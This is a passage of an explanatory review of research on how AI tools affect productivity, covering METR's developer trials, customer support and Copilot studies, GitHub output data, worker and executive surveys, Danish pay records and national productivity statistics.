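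More tasks dropped out afterwards because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the remaining tasks made working without it look faster than it was.

The lower pay makes the two trials harder to compare, since METR cannot tell how many people stayed away because AI had improved and how many because the pay had fallen.

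Agents also distorted the timings, because developers could work on another task while an agent ran. Counting the whole wait toward the first task overstates how long it took with AI, while leaving out too much of the wait understates it.

METR is probably right that the true speedup is larger than its estimates, but its argument relies on developers' expectations of where AI helps most, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, which the timings don't measure. The missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the error, so the results cannot support the enormous speedups that some developers report.

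### Trials in which everyone has AI

Researchers could randomly assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Programmers could then no longer keep out of the trial the tasks they want to do with AI, but even fewer enthusiasts would accept the risk of losing AI altogether. METR has considered this design, along with shorter trials, better pay and a return to fixed tasks.

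METR has also tried to measure time savings without a comparison group. It had a language model read transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. METR had checked those estimates against only 34 known times. The method also has the reverse of the trial's problem, because transcripts exist only for tasks that people chose to do with AI.

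METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot trial that gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of programmers refusing to work without it. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means giving an existing AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

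This is strong evidence that the model behind a coding tool matters, since changing it alone nearly halved the time on this task. The pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. It also shares the main weakness of the toy server trial, a single task chosen by the researchers. Program speed is easy to measure, so an AI system can test one change after another and keep what works, but much of a programmer's job can't be scored this way.

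### The slowdown as a verdict on current tools

The 2025 slowdown result still circulates as if it described AI today. In July 2026, five months after METR's update, the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网) reported it in *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a title that means "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The update has spread more slowly than the original result. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), the Birchtree blogger remembered the original study as "all over the place" but came across the February update only months after its release.

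Enthusiasts have misused the second trial in the same way. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts presenting it as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes a slowdown of 9 per cent. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* is more careful. It keeps the 19 per cent figure, but an October 2026 update added that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains.

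Neither number is much use for judging what ordinary users get from AI. The people who slowed down had years of experience with the specific code they were working on, and they used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Someone who writes an occasional script, or has just joined a project, is closer to the participants who gained in the earlier trials. The finding about self-reports gives enthusiasts more reason for caution, because a better model does not obviously make people better at judging how much time it saved them.

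## What happened when workplaces adopted AI tools

A short trial cannot show whether someone who finishes a task sooner gets more done over a month. That requires workplace records, such as how many customers a support agent helped, how long people spent on email or how much software a team finished. Studies using such records cover four weeks to several years. They mostly confirm that AI speeds up the work people use it for, but the effect tends to shrink, and sometimes disappears, by the time the work reaches a customer.

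### Comparing workers who get a tool at different times

Employers usually introduce a new tool to a few workers at a time, because licenses cost money and users need training. They rarely choose those workers at random, but researchers can still compare workers who have the tool with those who don't have it yet.

Suppose two support agents, Ana and Ben, each resolve 2.0 customer problems an hour in October. Ana gets an AI tool in November, but Ben doesn't get it until January. In December, Ana resolves 2.5 problems an hour and Ben 2.2. Ben's improvement suggests that agents were getting faster anyway, perhaps because they were gaining experience. Subtracting his gain of 0.2 from Ana's gain of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 0.3 problems an hour for the tool. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it works even if Ana was already the better agent.

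It assumes that, without the tool, Ana would have improved only as much as Ben. The assumption fails if her manager gave the tool first to the people who were improving fastest. Researchers can check whether the two groups were improving at the same rate beforehand, but they cannot observe how Ana would have done without the tool.

### Customer support with AI suggestions

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used this method to study 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large seller of business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

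The rollout was slow because only two people ran the training sessions and the company had paid for a limited number of places. In a typical team, the share of agents with access rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent in January 2021.

Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Some of that gap is not due to AI, because the agents who got the tool had already been resolving 2.0 an hour. To isolate the effect of the tool, the researchers fitted the equation

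*y* = *α* + *δ* + *β*·*AI* + *γ*·*X*

where *y* is the number of problems that an agent resolves per hour in a given month, *α* is that agent's usual level, and *δ* captures whatever affects everybody in that month, such as tax season. *AI* is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, and *X* stands for the agent's experience in the job. The estimate of *β* was 0.30, an increase of 15 per cent. Leaving out *α* and *X* would have produced a figure of 24 per cent, so the selection effect was large.

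Agents finished each chat about 9 per cent sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average they did not sacrifice quality for speed.

Most of the gain went to newer and less skilled agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour, and agents with two months' experience who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

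### When the tool stopped working

The support agents may have just been passing on the tool's answers, as many of Noy and Zhang's participants did with ChatGPT. Occasional outages made it possible to test this. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and agents got almost no suggestions for a while.

When the tool was down, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent sooner than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were much faster than before, but those who had used it for only a month were not. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and those who often ignored them were no faster even after months of access.

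Agents stayed faster than their old pace during outages of the AI tool, which is decent evidence that they had learned something and had not only been copying. The size of the effect is less believable. Chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the tool was working, but agents appeared to gain even more during outages, which learning alone does not explain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have asked different questions during them. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agents solved the problem.

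### Faster chats, same outcome

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly assigned an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer support agents from January 23 to February 19, 2024. The agents handled returns, refunds and similar problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. Two of the researchers work for Alibaba.

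Agents with access to the AI suggestions identified the problem 7.9 per cent sooner but finished the chat only 1.1 per cent sooner. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, so even a large improvement at that stage saves little time overall. Agents also used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using them to using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1 per cent.

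Customers rated agents with access to the AI tool 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. But they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats. This is probably because Alibaba's rules stayed the same, so agents who understood a complaint sooner had no more power to grant a refund.

AI did not clearly raise the share of customers whose problems agents solved at either company. At the software company, agents solved more problems per hour, which is a substantial gain for an employer. At Alibaba, the main benefit was a slightly quicker and more pleasant chat.

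The Alibaba results, like those from the software company, show larger gains for less skilled agents, but they look too strong. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also returned slightly more often. Some of the agents with the lowest ratings in one month were unlucky, and their ratings will tend to recover without help. But the estimated gain for the lowest-rated fifth is about as large as the entire rise in their ratings, which leaves no room for such a recovery.

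### Two fewer hours of email

Support agents do much the same task all day, so their employer can count what they produce. Output is harder to count for most office workers, who do many different tasks and can end up spending the time they save on one task on the others.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Researchers chose at random who got Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and writing, and used records of activity in those programs to measure how people spent their time. Eighty per cent of the workers with access used Copilot. In the second half of the trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email, which had previously taken the average worker nearly 12 hours. They also worked less outside regular hours.

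Copilot users spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before. The researchers detected no change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks. People spent as long in meetings and completed about as many documents. Some evidence suggested that they finished documents sooner, mainly those that several people had worked on, but the time savings were far smaller than the 40 per cent Noy and Zhang found.

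The paper's explanation is that people can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but they need their colleagues to agree before they can shorten a weekly meeting or have one person write twice as many reports, and most of those colleagues did not have the tool. Teams where more people had the tool did not clearly behave differently, but even in those teams only 37 per cent of close colleagues had access on average, which may have been too few to change how a team works.

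Employers may see little value in saving two hours if workers produce nothing more in that time. Workers still benefit from an evening without email, which a count of finished documents would miss. But the records do not show how people spent most of the time they saved, and neither do surveys of how many hours AI saves.

### From code to finished software

Software development leaves a more complete record than office work. Developers save their work in small batches called commits, bundle these into pull requests, and eventually publish a release, a version that people can install. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to see how far the gains from AI carried through these stages.

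The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the week of adoption would have made a poor comparison group, because many who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180 per cent. The table compares developers who had all three kinds of tool with developers who had none.

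| What developers produced | Amount with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent increase in commits came with only a 30 per cent increase in releases. The tools were not assigned at random, so developers may have adopted one just as they started a busy period. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing adopters with developers who were equally active on the day of adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Their estimate for the earliest tools is still higher than the 26 per cent increase that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials, although those trials counted pull requests rather than commits.

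The drop in gains from code to releases is also hard to interpret because the units differ in size. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same result, so a seventeenfold increase in code may overstate the gain. The number of releases may understate it if teams put more into each release instead of publishing more of them.

How much people use the software is a better test. Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, and sharply in Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by downloads or the number of ratings, did not rise, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which. The data also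 leave out software that companies build for themselves and unpublished scripts that people write for small tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

### How a faster task runs into a bottleneck

Suppose a team of programmers writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the number of changes to 20, the team can release only the 12 that its reviewers check, a gain of 20 per cent, and eight unchecked changes pile up every week. The team would still release only 12 if AI made the programmers ten times as fast.

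Review is one such bottleneck. A colleague has to understand each change well enough to spot mistakes, which can take longer if the person who submitted the change did not write it. Testing is another, because a change that works alone may break something elsewhere, so more changes mean more combinations to test. Teams also have to agree on what to build and when to release it, and a feature that one team finishes early may have to wait for another team's work.

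Demirer and colleagues describe the effect with a formula:

*G* = [*θ*·*A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*A* is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of one stage, such as writing code. *G* is the factor by which the next stage's output rises if the people there put in no more effort than before. The share *θ* measures how strongly the next stage's output depends on the material it receives, and *σ* measures how easily additional material can replace human effort. The data fit a *σ* of 0.25, which means additional material replaces human effort poorly.

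With that value, *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is one half, a number chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26 per cent, which is also the limit for any amount of code. The gain shrinks again at every later stage where people's capacity stays the same.

Unlike the analyst, whose report took up only a small part of her week, a programmer might spend the whole week writing code. The programmer could work twice as fast and still add little to what the company releases, because other people have to handle the code afterwards.

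### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers by email to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure this by the number of pull requests merged into the main program per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

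The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Over roughly the same period, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. Developers had started using AI at different times, which allowed a comparison like that of Ana and Ben. Their output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. The rest of the increase came in the same months for users and non-users. Better AI models may have contributed to it, or it may have been unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable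 from zero, though these methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

Little evidence suggests that engineers met the target by splitting the same work into more pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. These figures don't measure the value of the new code.

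Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The company's developers submitted about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company handled most of the excess by having AI review them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI tools reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19.

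Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they undo a change only if somebody notices that it is faulty, and fewer people were now checking. AI review also does not necessarily reduce the load on the remaining reviewers. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up, though teams with the worst backlogs may also be the most likely to adopt it.

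### Does the gain disappear or arrive late?

On a pessimistic interpretation, most of the additional code is wasted. People have limited time to review code, decide what to build and try new apps, so the code waits for review or goes into apps that nobody downloads. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects, gives this view some support. After projects adopted AI, their activity rose only briefly, if at all, and then declined, although in the main group of projects the decline could have been due to chance.

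The optimistic interpretation is that the gain will come once companies reorganize. As a precedent, He and colleagues point out that companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganized work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions. Almost no company had made comparable changes for AI when the email trial took place, so the trial could not have found their effects.

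AI tools are also taking on more of the later stages. The earliest coding tools raised releases by about 10 per cent, while agents that work alongside the developer and can also help prepare commits and pull requests raised them by 20 per cent. The researchers expect better AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Some companies are already removing human review without waiting for better AI. For example, *Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

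If the gain is only late, releases and use should start to catch up with the amount of code as companies adapt, even without better tools, whereas if the bottlenecks are permanent, the gap should remain until AI can also do the later work. The company that ordered its output doubled offers some support for the optimists, because its output kept rising for months after developers got the tools. But it achieved this partly by having people check less of the code. It has found a way around the bottleneck only if the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught. Otherwise it has postponed some of the work, and the faults will take longer to appear than the ten months that the records cover since the order.

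## Worker surveys, payroll records and national statistics

Most people work for employers whose records no researcher has examined, so researchers have to ask workers what AI does for them, then look for signs of the gain in pay, company results or national output. The answers range from saving a few per cent of the working week to doubling the value of someone's work. The available records contain little evidence that ordinary workers gain as much as the high figures suggest, though most of these records predate the newest tools.

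### Technical workers who report a doubling

The largest figures come from METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about value instead of speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

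METR asked the value question in three ways so that it could compare the answers. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many identical copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Somebody who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the last. The answers were moderately correlated, but METR was surprised that the first and last questions gave noticeably different results. It also removed 10 people whose answers had many anomalies, such as more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind. These checks identify careless respondents but not people who consistently overestimate.

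METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster while AI slowed them down, although its staff may also do different work or have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could inspect, had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this person had gained in quantity rather than value.

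The sample is also unlikely to be typical even of technical workers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI. Other respondents came from METR's professional networks or the social network X.

The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a large gain, but nobody actually had to pay, and some people named sums larger than their estimated wage. METR calls this evidence weak. The trend may be more reliable than the level. Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for a year later. The earlier figure matches surveys from the time, so faulty memory probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

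### Three hours a week in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) provides much better evidence on ordinary workers, surveying about 20,000 people a month in 11 countries. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that in the bank's June 2026 survey, 56 per cent of people who used AI at work said they completed more work and 47 per cent said its quality had improved. Users whose output had not risen most often attributed this to the extra time they spent reviewing what the AI produced. Others said AI did not suit their work or they found it hard to keep control of the process.

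Review also limited the gains at the software company that ordered a doubling of its output, but there the work piled up waiting for colleagues to review it. Many of the ECB's respondents seem to have been limited by having to check the work themselves. The survey did not record how long they spent checking, so it cannot show how much of the saving they lost.

Half of the users who completed more work also said that AI reduced the effort involved. Some of them may have mistaken less effort for faster work, as developers in METR's first trial perhaps did.

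In a separate study by ECB economists, the median AI user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of median working time (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). The share of workers using AI rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026, and 48.8 per cent of workers both used it and saved time. Multiplying 7.7 per cent by 48.8 per cent gives a saving of about 3.8 per cent of all working hours.

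That calculation is rough because it uses the median, whereas the total depends on the average. A few people reported very large savings, which raise the average above the median, so the total is above 3.8 per cent if the answers are accurate. But the largest claims may also be the least accurate, as METR found when it looked into its own.

Programmers account for many of the large savings. The roughly 8 per cent of workers who used AI to write or debug code reported saving almost eight hours a week. If eight hours is typical for this group, it alone saves about 1.6 per cent of all working hours. Far more people use AI to look things up or edit text, and they save much less.

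### Widespread but shallow

Adoption figures can overstate how much work people do with AI. In the euro area, only about 18 per cent of employed respondents use AI daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, studied AI use in the United States task by task. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which they regularly did and which they did with AI. Use was highest among managers and professionals and for tasks such as analyzing data and writing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI for many kinds of task, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers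 who do them use it.

Forecasters often start from scores that predict which tasks AI could help with. These scores explain only 7 to 44 per cent of the variation in AI use across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Forecasts such as Merali's multiply a speed gain by the share of tasks that AI could affect, so they overstate the effect while many people still do those tasks without AI.

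Counting what people type into chatbots is also unreliable, because it makes AI use look more concentrated in a few generic activities than it is. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset were classified as editing written materials, but only 2.4 per cent of US workers have an occupation that officially includes this task. A lawyer who polishes a contract is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that sees only the text may record the work as editing.

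Surveys elsewhere found smaller savings than the ECB's did. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several of them for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

| Survey and year of study | Time saved by users | Time saved across all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2026 | 7.7% (median) | 3.8% |
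| United States, 2025 | 5.4% (average) | 1.4% |
| South Korea, 2026 | 3.8% (average) | 1.4% |

The surveys used different questions and ran in different months, so the differences between countries may mean little. Across the surveys, estimates of the typical user's time savings range from one and a half to three hours in a 40-hour week.

### How 40 per cent becomes 4

The half-hour trials found that AI cut the time for a writing task by about 40 per cent. As with the analyst's report, the saving over the whole week is much smaller. If AI cuts a fraction *r* from the time for tasks that fill a share *s* of the week, the saving is

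*S* = *s* × *r*

A 40 per cent cut in the time spent on tasks that fill 10 per cent of the week saves 4 per cent of working hours. The table shows the saving for different values of both numbers.

| Share of the week the tasks fill | AI cuts their time by 20% | By 40% | By 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the week AI has to help with to produce a given saving. For the ECB's median user to save 7.7 per cent of the week at a 40 per cent cut, AI has to help with tasks that fill 19 per cent of it, or about seven and a half hours, which is believable for an office worker. The Korean average requires tasks that fill less than 10 per cent of the week.

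Working three times as fast cuts the time a task takes by two thirds. To double their output, METR's respondents would have to work at that speed with AI on tasks that used to take up three quarters of their working time, and fill the freed half of the week with equally valuable work. A programmer who directs agents all day might come close, but a teacher or a nurse could not, however good the model, because a chatbot can do too little of the job.

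Two corrections make the saving smaller. If checking the output takes a quarter of the time saved, a 4 per cent saving falls to 3 per cent. And if only half of the workforce uses AI, a 3 per cent saving among users is 1.5 per cent across the whole workforce.

The arithmetic shows that the trials and the surveys can both be right, but it does not prove that they are. The same 4 per cent would result if AI cut the time by 20 per cent on twice as many tasks, or if people saved 2 per cent and exaggerated the saving. Researchers need evidence other than workers' own estimates to tell these explanations apart.

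### Danish answers and Danish pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish workers' survey answers to monthly government records of their pay, hours and occupation. In late 2024, Denmark's statistics office invited 115,000 people to take the survey, drawn from 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. About 25,000 replied. The records run to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

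Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their hours, according to Merola and colleagues. Chatbot users also earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and about 4 per cent more if not. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' pay had changed since November 2022, the same method used to separate Ana's improvement from Ben's. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. When asked, 97.7 per cent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

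This result is weaker evidence about productivity than it seems. A worker who produces 3 per cent more gets a 3 per cent raise only if the employer notices and passes on the whole gain. If the employer passes on half, pay rises by 1.5 per cent, and the study cannot rule out an effect that small. Recorded hours are even weaker evidence, because a salaried employee who finishes a report early usually stays until the end of the day.

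Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. This is harder to explain, because an hour is an eighth of an eight-hour day, and even a modest share of that gain should have shown up in their pay. These workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or their employers may have kept the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some people accept the same pay in return for easier or more interesting work.

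They think that employers adapted to AI mostly by rearranging tasks. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks. In the Korean survey, however, the share of the working day people spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. People may be reluctant to say in a survey that they use AI to work less, and the wording of the question probably affects their answers too.

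Some of the time also went to work that AI had created. Even where employers had no AI policy, 12 per cent of users had additional work because of chatbots, and about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or complying with rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly because their students used them. A survey limited to users' time savings would miss this extra work.

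The first version of the study appeared in April 2025 and ruled out average effects above 1 per cent, as FlowingData (2025) reported. The revision of March 2026 has a new title and rules out only average effects above 2 per cent, but it reaches the same conclusion about pay and hours. Its data still end in December 2024. The Danish study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not raise their users' pay, but it cannot show the effects of the agents of 2026.

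### What executives report

Surveys of executives could reveal gains to companies that do not reach workers' pay. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

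AI may have had some effect at the four firms in five where executives reported none. These executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week themselves, and a quarter did not use it at all. They would also struggle to notice a gain of 1 or 2 per cent among everything else that changed in three years. Their answers are strong evidence against a doubling of productivity across the whole workforce, but almost no evidence against savings of the size that the ECB found.

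A survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives found similarly modest gains. Their answers implied productivity gains in 2025 of about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 per cent in most other industries, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research by the economist Imas. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. But the gains they perceived were well above what their revenue figures implied. They may overestimate AI's effects, much as their employees do, or the revenue may come later.

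Using data from 2019 to 2024 on more than 12,000 European firms, researchers estimated a larger effect, with AI adoption raising output per worker by 4 per cent, and by more at firms that also spent on training. The data start three years before ChatGPT, so part of this effect probably comes from older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts demand or detects faults, rather than chatbots.

Merola and colleagues conclude that savings of a few per cent of working hours have not yet raised measured output, earnings or employment. They borrow the term "aggregation paradox" for the contrast between this finding and the large gains in trials. The small size of the expected effect explains much of the paradox. A saving of 1.4 per cent of all hours, part of which people spend on breaks or checking, would be hard to find in any company's accounts.

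### Is AI visible in national productivity?

Governments measure labor productivity by dividing what the economy produces by the hours people work. In early 2026 several economists concluded from this figure that AI was having an effect. Imas had written that the gains had not appeared in national statistics, but changed that assessment in March after the US government revised its data.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer support study, made the case in the Financial Times that February. The revision had removed about 403,000 jobs from the count for 2025, while output had kept growing strongly. Fewer workers producing that output meant higher productivity, which he estimated had grown by roughly 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade. Jason Furman, an economist who had been skeptical, came to agree that AI may be contributing. *AI makes its way into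 the office* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that ECB economists think AI may already be partly responsible for several quarters of improving productivity in the euro area.

The timing and direction of the rise in US productivity growth fit an effect from AI, but the rise looks too large for AI to explain all of it. Growth in 2025 was 1.3 percentage points above the ten-year average. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that year that generative AI might have raised US productivity by up to 1.3 per cent in total since ChatGPT's release, or about half a percentage point a year. Their estimate relies on workers' own reports and assumes that saved time becomes output. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, put AI's contribution in 2025 at about 0.01 percentage points, using a narrower measure that excludes growth due to additional equipment.

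The choice of baseline also matters. By Furman's figures, productivity grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year over the six years to the end of 2025. ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period, and few people used AI at work for some time afterwards, so something else must already have been raising productivity. Growth in 2025 was only about half a percentage point above the six-year average, a difference that can disappear with the next data revision or a few weak quarters.

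Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. An ECB (2026) speech cites one estimate, using a measure like Penn Wharton's, that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity in total over ten years, and another that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points every year in countries such as the United States.

Even a clear and lasting rise in national productivity would not show how much individual users gain. National statistics have no comparison group, because there is no American economy without AI to measure against. Productivity can also rise without anyone working faster. If a recession closes the least productive firms, the average goes up. If a company replaces 50 support agents with a chatbot that handles the same number of customers, its output per hour rises too, and the gain appears in the statistics as AI productivity even though no employee has saved any time.

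Statistics can just as easily understate the gains from AI. National accounts leave out any free time that AI gives employees and the value of free tools to people at home. Companies that spend months training staff and reorganizing work around AI may look less productive at first, because the hours are recorded immediately and the results come later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It is a reasonable explanation for weak figures, but people can use it to excuse any weak result unless they specify how long the dip should last.

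Linked records like Denmark's avoid most of these problems because they follow the same people before and after they start using AI. If they were extended to 2025 and 2026, they could show whether people who report large time savings from agents have begun to earn more or change jobs faster than their colleagues.

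## Who gets the productivity gains

Trial and survey evidence seems to conflict on who benefits most from AI. In the trials of writing and customer support, beginners and weaker performers improved most. In surveys, people who say AI saves them time are disproportionately educated, well paid and senior.

Trials and surveys can both be right because they measure different things. A trial gives people a tool and a task that suits it, then measures how much the tool helps. A survey also reflects who uses AI at all and how much of their job it can help with, so people who could gain a great deal from AI but never use it show no gain.

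### A business problem in Argentina

Most trials cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less schooling, because employers have already selected the participants. Even the consultants who rank in the bottom half at BCG, for example, have passed its hiring process. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes a trial that recruited through survey companies instead. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45 took part online. The 520 people in the lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree, if they had started one. The other 654 had completed more than half.

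Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. They had to study a report with text, a chart and a table, answer three questions about what had gone wrong, and propose a solution. The best answers earned about $18 in supermarket gift cards, or more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

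An AI model graded the answers, giving two thirds of the weight to content and one third to writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers, without knowing who had used the chatbot, and their scores were close to the model's. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, relative to the average of the lower-education group without AI.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
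|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

Access to the chatbot reduced the gap between more and less educated people from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations, or by about three quarters. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with the chatbot did much better than more educated people without it.

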